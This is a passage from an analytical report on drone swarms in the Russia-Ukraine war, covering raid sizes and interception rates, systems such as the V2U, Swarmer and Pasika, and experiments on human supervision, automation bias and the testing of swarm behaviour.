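The 2025 figures come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security. Those for March to July 2026 come mostly from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, which the data analyst Marcus Welsch produces with Kyiv Dialogue and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The April rate combines the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count of 722 drones that the defence missed with the launch total in the Institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The October count is the Ukrainian General Staff's, from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).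 The November count is from the blog Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

These counts use different methods. Anokhin classes every drone as either intercepted or a hit, with no separate category for one that crashed in a field. The monitor counts the drones that the defence failed to stop separately from the places they struck. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* quotes the monitor's figure of 987 unstopped drones for December 2025, while Anokhin's figure is 886. The October 2026 count includes only strike drones, not decoys, so its 75% is not directly comparable with the other months. All the figures depend on Ukrainian forces' reports of their own success.

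Strike drones made up about 60% of launches in the last three months of 2025, and the rest were decoys. By Anokhin's count, 17% of the drones launched in December 2025 hit something, or about 29% if the total excludes decoys.

The raids vary greatly in size. In November 2025 they ranged from 96 drones to 707. Russia launched more than 500 drones on each of 15 nights in 2025, according to a review of the year by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XV* reports that the largest wave recorded up to the end of March 2026 came on 23 and 24 March, when Russia launched 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours.

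Anokhin found that Russia's largest drone raids generally had the lowest hit rates. Under the salvo equation, larger raids should have higher hit rates, because every additional drone gets through once the defence is saturated. Russia launched 653 drones on 5–6 December 2025 and scored 60 hits (about 9%), and on 26–27 December it launched 519 and scored 25 (about 5%). In some raids of 100 to 200 drones, 40% to 50% hit something. Small raids can also fail, as on 13–14 December, when about ten of 138 drones hit.

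Large raids contain more decoys, but decoys do not explain the difference, which is just as wide among strike drones alone, at about 8% in the least successful large raids and 70% to 80% in the successful smaller ones. Distance probably explains more of it. Anokhin notes that targets near the front line or the border are easier to hit because the flight is short, while some of the least successful large raids went deep into Ukraine.

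Spread over 24 hours, 982 drones and missiles average only about 41 an hour across a large country. A record raid may therefore never saturate any single air-defence unit, while a much smaller raid on one town might. National totals are also a poor guide to how heavily a particular city is attacked. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports a count by the Ukrainian outlet Texty of more than 630 drones over the capital between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

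Launching more drones did not reliably get more of them through. Russia launched 5,298 in October 2025 and 6,462 in March 2026, but the number that Ukraine failed to stop fell from 1,077 to 671, according to Kyiv Dialogue. The interception rate did not drop in the two largest waves. Russia sent fewer waves of more than 400 drones in early 2026 than in the previous autumn, and Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) suggests that it did so because the big waves had been no better at getting through. Ukraine had also expanded its defences. In March, President Zelensky said Ukrainian companies could make 2,000 interceptor missiles and drones a day.

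Faster drones made more difference than larger raids. Between June and July 2026, Russian launches fell by 15%, but the share that Ukraine stopped also fell, from 90.1% to 86.8%, so the number that got through rose from about 570 to about 640. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes this mainly to new models, above all the jet-powered Geran-4, which flies about three times as fast as the older Geran-2. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine stopped 77.4% of 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91% of the other types, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Higher speed gives defenders less time to shoot, whether or not the drones communicate with each other.

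Large numbers of drones also wear down a defence. Anokhin argues that the drones in the biggest raids serve mainly to use up Ukraine's interceptors so that the far more expensive missiles get through. The 2026 war with Iran had a similar effect on the United States and its allies. Kyiv Dialogue cites an estimate that they fired 800 Patriot interceptors at Iranian drones and ballistic missiles in the first days of that war, while Ukraine had received about 600 in four years. The Economist's article describes thousands of Iranian drones attacking cities, airfields and oil facilities. Neither account mentions the drones coordinating in flight.

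An earlier Iranian raid, in June 2025, is better described. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that more than 100 drones set out on the 1,700-kilometre flight to Israel and could not adjust their course in response to events on the way. Fighter jets, Israel's Iron Dome system and an American destroyer shot them down.

Russia may be starting to link its drones. More Shaheds now carry cameras and radio modems, which let an operator steer them around defences, though this makes them remotely piloted and not a swarm. In March 2026 debris turned up near Kyiv from Lancets, small attack drones with a range of about 40 kilometres that Russia normally uses only at the front. Kyiv Dialogue mentions two possible explanations, that a Shahed had controlled the Lancets through a mesh network or that Russia had planted the debris to frighten people. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign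 in October* attributes part of the change in hit rates to improving "swarm coordination", which may mean only better timing and routes.

Ukraine now sends even larger numbers of drones into Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the Russian defence ministry's reports and gets 15,800 Ukrainian drones shot down in November, including 1,441 in one night. The ministry publishes only the number it claims to have destroyed, so outsiders cannot calculate an interception rate or tell whether Ukraine's larger raids do any better than its smaller ones.

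### The V2U

Russia's V2U attack drone is considerably more advanced than the Shahed. According to The Economist's article, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which marks its place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the second most important. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it takes over the red drone's target.

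The V2U adjusts to its neighbours without a person's command, which makes the group a simple swarm. The drones follow one another by camera, not radio, so the method fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. That drone may then move ahead of its place in line and pull the drones behind it out of order. If the group attacks a column of four trucks, two or three drones could attack the first truck while the last drives away.

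The people who launch the V2U presumably decide the order of the colours and which kinds of target matter most. If the drone is as independent as its reputation suggests, nobody approves individual strikes, and the human is out of the loop. It is uncertain how independent the drone is. The CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande calls the V2U "fully autonomous" immediately after saying that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Both statements could be roughly true if the drone can find and strike a truck by itself but depends on people to plan the mission.

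The Economist's article gives no source for the colour rule. It also gives no typical group size, hit rate or estimate of how often the queue breaks down, so the V2U is evidence that Russia has fielded this kind of coordination, but not that the coordination improves results.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 FPV drones. Ukrainian agents had hired drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to haul wooden sheds on flatbed trucks for thousands of kilometres. Near the bases the roofs of the sheds lifted and the drones flew out. Ukraine's security service claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft. Scientific American reports that more cautious counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

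Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones remotely and chose the targets as long as the link held. If the signal lagged or failed, software trained on images of the bombers took over and steered the drone to a weak point on the aircraft. Planners had selected both the type of aircraft and the aiming point beforehand.

Scientific American treats this ability to recognise a target unaided as the threshold at which drones become more than a mass launch. But each drone has the ability on its own, so 117 of them could all attack the same bomber. The operation belongs on the rung where the attacker divides the targets before launch, though its pilots could correct the plan as they flew. Veselov similarly credits the result to eighteen months of preparation, including the choice of targets, the smuggling, the deception and the timing.

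Launching the drones from just outside the bases left the defenders very little time to shoot. Coordination between the drones would probably have added little, because it adds few hits when defenders shoot down few drones.

The strategic effect was large enough to raise fears of escalation, because Russia's long-range bombers are part of its nuclear forces. Yet Veselov doubts that one such strike amounts to a lasting capability, since Ukraine would have to repeat the effect after Russia had learned the method.

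### Ukraine's coordinated groups

Ukraine has also used task-sharing drones in combat, in much smaller groups. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital transformation minister and now defence minister, said that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms.

The best-described system comes from Swarmer, a company whose software runs on many types of drone. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. The operator draws a zone to search, studies the targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the strikes. The software decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, its remaining battery power and the bombs it carries. This method of coordination resembles bidding in an auction and makes the group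 a swarm.

A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." The drones also determine how many bombs to drop, because the bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute to limit exposure to jamming. The bombers might therefore continue for most of a minute before receiving an order to stop.

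The crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator. Three people for three drones is a clear improvement on the three to six that Bondar and Mande count for a single FPV strike, but it is still far from one person commanding dozens.

Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones and, according to the same summary, was preparing a test of 100, with software designed for as many as 690. The summary calls coordinated swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine, but Veselov, writing in August 2026, describes their combat use as tactical, with nothing close to hundreds of drones working together.

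The company's own figures are much larger. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or roughly 110 a day. They state that they develop such systems, but they do not say how many missions involved more than one drone. The count might include missions in which the software only helped a single bomber to navigate without satellites. The Economist's article dates the first reported success of the three-drone group to September 2025, well over a year after Swarmer's count begins. The officer's figure of 100 uses is easier to interpret, because it comes from a user and refers to the coordinated system.

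Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"). FPV drones with Pasika fly themselves to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator orders them to attack particular targets. The operator decides on every target and when to strike it. Nothing in the published description has the drones dividing the targets among themselves, so this is an operator-directed group.

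A drone operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the call sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast to stop with individual drones. With Pasika, five drones are already overhead when the assault begins, whereas if a pilot has to launch each one after that, the fifth may arrive minutes after the first. Samosud's account is useful because he or she is not selling the product, but it is one person's judgement and gives no figures for the assaults that got through.

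Auterion's Nemyx software may also be in use in Ukraine. Lorenz Meier, who runs the company, told The Economist that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The Florida demonstration had left open whether Nemyx could do this. If it works in combat, Nemyx belongs at the top of the ladder, although the operator still selects the targets.

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 6 November, describes a fourth system, which carries supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans a route for each drone so they do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control in the final minutes of each mission.

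The hand-over keeps a person in charge of the hardest part, but it also limits the size of the group. If a flight to the front took 20 minutes and the operator flew the last three by hand, one operator could take over a drone every three minutes, with six or seven on their way at any time. Any more would have to wait in the air. The ministry does not mention the drones reassigning tasks among themselves, so this too is an operator-directed group.

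The 108th battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system, according to the ministry. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a before-and-after comparison. But the ministry does not give the number of deliveries, drones or crews, and the battalion might have received more drones that month.

### Why coordination is hard to see

On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described "massive" Ukrainian strikes, with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which hit targets up to 20 kilometres deep and helped Ukrainian troops to advance quickly. The Economist's article suggests that swarms may have played a role. From the ground, however, drones following a good timetable look much the same as drones adjusting to their losses. The commentators could report the number of drones and the damage, but establishing coordination would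 require the radio traffic, the software's records, or several cases in which a drone went down and another visibly took over its target.

The people who have records of how swarms were used in combat have reasons to withhold them. Israel kept its use of drones in Gaza secret during the fighting and later disclosed only part of it. Describing how drones exchange messages would help an enemy jam them. Companies have an incentive to publicise their successes, but outsiders cannot check a total such as 100,000 missions without knowing what counts as a mission.

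No army has published a comparison of linked and unlinked drones in the same fight. To put a number on the value of coordination, The Times of Israel cited a 2018 simulation by Major Sean Williams, an American officer. In it, 800 drones in a swarm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 acting independently, with every other capability the same. Other capabilities are never equal in battle, since a unit that receives coordinated drones may also get better cameras, better radios and more training.

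The groups in regular use are also too small for coordination to add many hits. Three pilots in the same dugout can agree aloud on who attacks which truck, so the software mainly helps by freeing two of them. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in early 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to build mesh networks that can carry enough data between them.

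## Experiments on people supervising swarms

Weak radio links limit the size of a swarm, and so does the person in charge. Swarmer's groups in Ukraine have three people for three drones, while teams in the American OFFSET trials reported one person in charge of more than a hundred vehicles. Researchers have studied this gap with simulators, online experiments and field measurements. Most asked how many vehicles a person can keep track of, and few asked whether that person can still judge what each vehicle is about to attack.

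### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at a required level of performance. The simplest formula for it assumes that the person attends to one vehicle at a time:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can run alone + time it needs attention) ÷ time it needs attention

Suppose a drone can search for four and a half minutes before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 30 seconds. The whole cycle lasts five minutes, long enough for one operator to instruct ten drones, so the fan-out is ten. The earlier estimate that one Ukrainian operator could keep six or seven supply drones on their way follows from the same formula.

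Real operators manage fewer drones because drones do not need help in an orderly rotation. If the gaps between requests and the time each request takes both vary randomly around the same averages, with exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about a minute for each of the ten drones, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the time. Switching between drones also takes time. If the operator needs ten seconds to work out where the next drone is and what it was doing, each request takes 40 seconds of attention and the fan-out drops to 7.75, or seven whole drones.

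The formula gives a different answer for every task and every piece of software, so no single limit applies to all swarms. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* before reporting their own experiments. In an older series of studies that illustrates it, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five reserve soldiers, each with at least four years' experience of operating military drones, to monitor the engine, communications and other readings of several simulated aircraft. At first the soldiers saw one aircraft at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist. Checking each aircraft took five minutes, and the soldiers, who had five to watch, could not imagine adding a sixth.

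The researchers then put all the aircraft on the screen together and marked any reading outside its normal range. Checking an aircraft now took two minutes, and the soldiers spotted most faults within seconds. They did equally well with ten aircraft. With further help from the software, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15, but the limit was three when operators also had to manage the missions and the cameras. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise either limit, depending on which tasks it counted.

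Porat and colleagues also compared one operator with a team handling the same number of vehicles. The team usually did better, but a single operator had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because team members then spent their time coordinating with each other.

Newer displays may again raise the number of drones one person can supervise. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a three-dimensional model of the scene that floats in front of the operator, with layers for the mission, safety and the surroundings. Six experienced pilots used it to manage up to 15 simulated drones inspecting a building. It helped them follow events and know when they, rather than the software, were in control. A test with six pilots can show designers what to improve, but it is too small to establish how many drones most pilots could handle. According to *Robots in Crisis and Disaster Management*,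 a 2026 review, evaluations of new ways to control robots have usually relied on small samples or simplified tasks.

### Ways to command a swarm

Once a person gives orders to the whole group, adding a vehicle no longer adds a fixed amount of work. How much attention the person must give the swarm then depends mostly on the kind of order.

Choosing a play means picking a ready-made tactic, such as surrounding a building, and adjusting it to the situation. The operator does this before giving the order, and the vehicles then carry it out by themselves.

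Setting an area gives the operator more freedom than choosing from a fixed list of tactics. In the map-shading system of Meyer and colleagues, the operator can also mark places the robots must avoid and redraw the map while the robots are moving. One version used a screen whose friction changes under the finger, so a soldier could feel where the buildings were without looking down.

An operator can also set parameters, the numbers that govern how the vehicles behave, such as how strongly a place of interest attracts them. *A new paradigm for marine ecological monitoring through swarm intelligence, digital twins* proposes letting operators set parameters and choose group behaviours for robots that monitor marinas and fish tanks. Changing a number takes seconds, but the effect can be hard to predict, for the same reason Reynolds could not predict his flock. A small increase in attraction might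 bunch the vehicles together and leave half the area unwatched.

Steering a leader is easier to understand. The operator controls one vehicle and the others follow or adapt to it. The operator must give it almost constant attention while it is moving. Meyer and colleagues add that one vehicle has less influence as the group grows, and that the enemy may destroy the leader.

A person has the most control over each attack when they approve every action individually. For example, the software proposes striking a particular truck and waits for a decision. The person's workload grows with the number of targets the swarm finds, regardless of how many vehicles it has. Five drones that find 40 trucks keep a commander far busier than 50 drones that find two.

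Most real systems combine these methods, for instance by letting a commander draw the search area and then approve each strike. Giving more of the work to software reduces the person's workload but does not eliminate it. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2022 review, points out that the person still has to make sense of everything the swarm reports.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

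The best-known measurement of a swarm commander at work comes from the last OFFSET exercise. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the team led by Raytheon BBN, the rival of the Northrop Grumman team whose trial was described earlier. The commander used a virtual-reality display to launch a prepared mission plan and to add or adjust plays during the mission. They also had to notice when vehicles lost contact among the buildings.

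For about ten days, sensors on the commander's body fed an algorithm that estimated workload from five components. The commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Adams said in an interview, Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that the overloads lasted three to five minutes. They typically came at moments of high stress, such as when gusts reached 29 miles per hour and the team had never flown in such wind. Workload also peaked while the commander was preparing a play and dropped once the vehicles had their orders. Launching the mission plan hardly changed workload.

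Software did much to make this possible. Small drones fly for about 20 minutes on a battery, so keeping a hundred in the air would take five replacements a minute, or one every 12 seconds. Anyone arranging that by hand would have no time for the mission. In the Raytheon BBN swarm, a drone with a low battery automatically called for a replacement. In terms of the formula, the software lengthened the time that each vehicle could run alone.

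The result comes from very few people. Adams and colleagues refer in their abstract to "the swarm commander", a member of the team that built the system. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions several trained commanders without giving a number. One or a handful of experts can show that the job is possible, but an army would need to know how many ordinary soldiers could learn it and how long that would take. Conditions such as the wind and the number of vehicles also changed from day to day, so nobody can tell how much of the workload came from the size of the swarm. Adams called the data a first step and "not a final solution".

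Completing a mission is also a coarse measure of performance. A commander might finish the search while missing a dozen warnings. Three to five minutes of overload is also a long time in an attack: in the destroyer simulation described earlier, a Phalanx gun had about seven seconds to shoot at each drone.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat loses vehicles and may receive new ones. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching, in two online studies with 34 participants in all. Each participant watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map according to Reynolds's flocking rules. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. The participant then chose its colour from four options and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

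In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two from one clip to the next. These changes made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people rated a swarm as no harder, and sometimes easier, than after a clip of a same-sized swarm. After a small decrease, they rated it as no easier, and sometimes harder. Hunt and colleagues call this a workload residue, meaning that the effort of watching the larger swarm had not worn off.

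In the second study, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the swarm size changed by 4 to 16 drones. A change of four had much the same effect on perceived effort as a change of two. With changes of eight or more, that effect disappeared, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful.

Hunt and colleagues believe that a large change startles people into starting afresh, but with so few participants this explanation is tentative. The pattern after small changes has a simpler explanation: people may give each clip a rating close to the previous one.

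One implication worth testing is that a commander may get less relief from a shrinking swarm than its size suggests, because an enemy who shoots down drones one or two at a time produces the small decreases after which felt effort stayed high. Reinforcements that arrive all at once may lower accuracy when the commander most needs it. Hunt and colleagues caution that they tested only monitoring, much of which software can do. In practice, a commander would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

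### Following the machine's advice

A commander who approves attacks proposed by software can err through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the advice even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

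*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments that found evidence of automation bias. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and were asked which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second.

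Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. Participants could not look at the marked image again or learn whether their earlier answers had been right, so a second opinion was the only help they had. The participants were students and members of the public.

People with military training have resisted bad advice better than the public. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with an algorithm, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the trials where the algorithm was wrong,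 the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences in skill and background.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is probably misleading. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials. The 702 participants each saw five easier images, and four of the nine versions of the test used an algorithm, which would give about 1,560 trials with an algorithm. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

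The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing really took place and covered the conditions in which they would use the system.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and had to shoot only if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference. The cadets could see what the stranger was holding, and they trusted their eyes. A commander looking at a blurred picture from one of fifty drones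 can rely less on what they see.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system that recommends targets. According to its abstract, reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants were reluctant to follow the algorithm, above all when an attack would cause high collateral damage, but adding explanations reduced their reluctance. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is apparently the same experiment, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the algorithm, and that the gap closed when they had more detail. He warns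 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A reader of Schneier's post pointed to a tension between the paper and reports it cites from Gaza, that operators approved targets suggested by Lavender, an Israeli system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong. Even so, an operator in a war may see hundreds of suggestions from a system that has nearly always been right, while a participant in an experiment judges only a few cases.

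Experience of a system being right may matter more than rank or training. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 medical review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias when experts did a realistic version of their own job. Still, the radiologists' results show that expertise does not guarantee protection against this bias, particularly once people have come to trust a system.

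Time pressure makes people rely more on automation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw the photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, saw the answer of a system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds and in 14.8% after ten.

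The advice raised the average accuracy of Hua's participants from 65% to 79%. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues likewise found, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, that recommendations made people faster and more accurate at managing simulated unmanned vehicles. But Hua's participants would have done better still by accepting every verdict. They overruled some correct verdicts and often accepted wrong ones. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell more under time pressure (by 44% after two seconds of viewing and 31% after ten), but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference could be chance.

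In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on spotting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues to possible targets did not improve detection when participants were alert.

### Finishing a mission and judging an attack

These experiments fall into two groups that public debate tends to merge. Adams and colleagues studied whether a person can complete a mission with a swarm, while the experiments on advice tested whether a person can tell a good target from a bad one. A commander may do the first well and the second badly, so a fan-out of a hundred for searching a town doesn't show how many vehicles one person could supervise when approving attacks there.

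Suppose 50 drones search a district for three hours and ask their commander to approve 40 attacks. If the requests were spread evenly, one would arrive every four and a half minutes. If the drones find a convoy and all 40 requests arrive within two minutes, the commander has an average of three seconds to bring up each picture, look at it, decide and press a button.

When Hua's participants had two seconds to look and as long as they liked to answer, they were right 77.6% of the time, even with help from a system that was right 92.3% of the time. If the same rates held for the convoy, the software alone would misjudge about three of the 40 vehicles, and the commander and software together about nine. This is only an illustration, because the participants were judging faces rather than trucks, and trained officers may do much better. But it shows that a hurried human check can add more mistakes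 than it removes. The check might still be worth having if it caught the worst mistakes, such as misjudging a bus full of civilians, but Hua's participants were poor at catching the system's errors at every viewing time.

If a proper look takes 30 seconds, one person can judge four vehicles in the two minutes. Judging all 40 in that time would take ten people. One person would need 20 minutes, and the convoy may have gone by then. Adding drones to the swarm would not help, because the limit is how fast people can judge the vehicles.

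Commanders can avoid making 40 separate judgements at three seconds each in several ways, but each has a drawback. They can approve an attack on the convoy as a whole, but that single judgement does not cover a bus that joins the road afterwards. They can let unanswered requests lapse, but then 36 vehicles escape and the pressure to approve faster grows. Or they can let the drones attack unless someone objects, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. That person then has three seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, and a moment's inattention results in an attack.

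Requests for approval are likely to bunch together, because an attacker who wants to saturate a defence needs its strikes to land at about the same time. The commander therefore has the least time for each target when coordination is most valuable. An overload of three to five minutes, like those that Adams described, would last longer than the whole episode. The commander could finish the mission feeling capable throughout without having examined any target properly.

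A January 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that when software filters out the alternatives and shows a commander one "best" target, approving it is no longer a choice, however long the commander looks. It proposes requiring such systems to show competing explanations, other targets and their own uncertainty, even if this slows them down. In the convoy example, every extra item on the screen would reduce the number of vehicles one person could judge.

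Whether a three-second approval could ever count as meaningful human control is a question for lawyers and diplomats, but researchers could measure how accurate such approvals are. They could hide a known number of wrong targets among a swarm's requests, vary how fast the requests arrive, and count how many of the wrong targets the commander catches. None of the experiments described here did this with a swarm.

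## What testing can show about a swarm's behaviour

A commander with three seconds to judge each target must trust that the swarm will behave as it did in tests. How far tests can justify that trust depends on what the commander is trying to predict.

### Paths, overall effects and worst cases

Suppose 20 armed drones are sent to search a valley for missile launchers and attack any they find. The commander might want to predict the path of each drone, the group's overall effect (such as how many launchers it will destroy), or the worst thing the group could do.

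Nobody can predict each drone's path far in advance, because it depends on the wind, the enemy and the other drones. Commanders rarely need to. An artillery officer cannot predict where a particular shell will land, but knows how widely shells scatter and keeps friendly troops outside that area. Individual paths matter mainly to other aircraft nearby, and planners can keep those aircraft away by reserving a box of airspace for the swarm, as they learned to do for the Perdix drones.

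To decide whether a swarm is worth sending, a commander needs to know its overall effect. This effect can vary much less than the paths of individual vehicles, and a few dozen realistic trials can measure it. Whether sending the swarm is acceptable at all depends on the worst case, and averages provide almost no information about that. If the swarm attacked a column of ambulances once in a thousand missions, 30 trials would have only a 3% chance of including such an attack.

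Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it fails. Most complex systems behave predictably in ordinary conditions, so he thinks it is a mistake to call them unpredictable. But nobody can establish exactly where those conditions end.

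*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability. People should be able to anticipate what a system will do and follow its reasons for doing it. Reynolds understood his flock's rules but still could not predict its behaviour. A trained swarm might do the same thing in every test without anyone being able to explain why, so nobody could tell whether it would do the same in untested conditions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a swarm's "reasoning" may be so alien to people that they cannot oversee it during an attack or work out afterwards what to change.

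UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the announcement of Holland Michel's study, says policymakers have no clear way to measure whether a system is predictable enough, let alone enforce such a threshold.

### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose each drone can be in one of ten conditions, such as searching, attacking, low on battery or out of contact. Eight drones then have 10⁸ possible combinations of conditions, and a simulator that checked a million a second would finish in under two minutes. Fifty drones have 10⁵⁰, which would take the same simulator about 3 × 10³⁶ years. The review *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) concludes that making each drone safe does not make the swarm safe.

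Losses and broken links multiply the cases to test. A swarm of fifty drones can lose ten in more than 10 billion ways, and it may matter which ten, because they could include the only drones linking two halves of the group. Eight drones have 28 possible links, and if each can work or fail, there are about 268 million patterns of working links. Most of these cases turn out alike, so testers can use a sample to represent them. But the sample can miss the few dangerous cases that differ, because testers don't know in advance which those are.

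A partly broken vehicle can harm a swarm more than one that has failed completely. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a robot that kept the whole swarm from moving on because its wheels would not turn, though it otherwise worked. If it had failed completely, the others could have left it behind. Tests that only switch vehicles off would miss this problem.

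Sampling is even less reliable when there is an enemy, because the enemy chooses the conditions. If a swarm fails in one condition out of a million, a thousand random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding that condition. An enemy who discovers it, perhaps by taking apart a crashed drone, can create it on purpose and make the swarm fail every time.

Testers can imitate the enemy by searching for weak points. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) does this for spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite-navigation signals. It uses simulations to find cases where falsifying one drone's position causes another drone in the swarm to crash. Under one control method, the other drones hit obstacles, and under a second they could also hit each other. One version of the search found no weaknesses in the second control method but another version did, so a failure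 to find weaknesses may only mean that the search method was unsuitable.

### What a clean record proves

If a swarm fails in a fraction p of its missions, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. It may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

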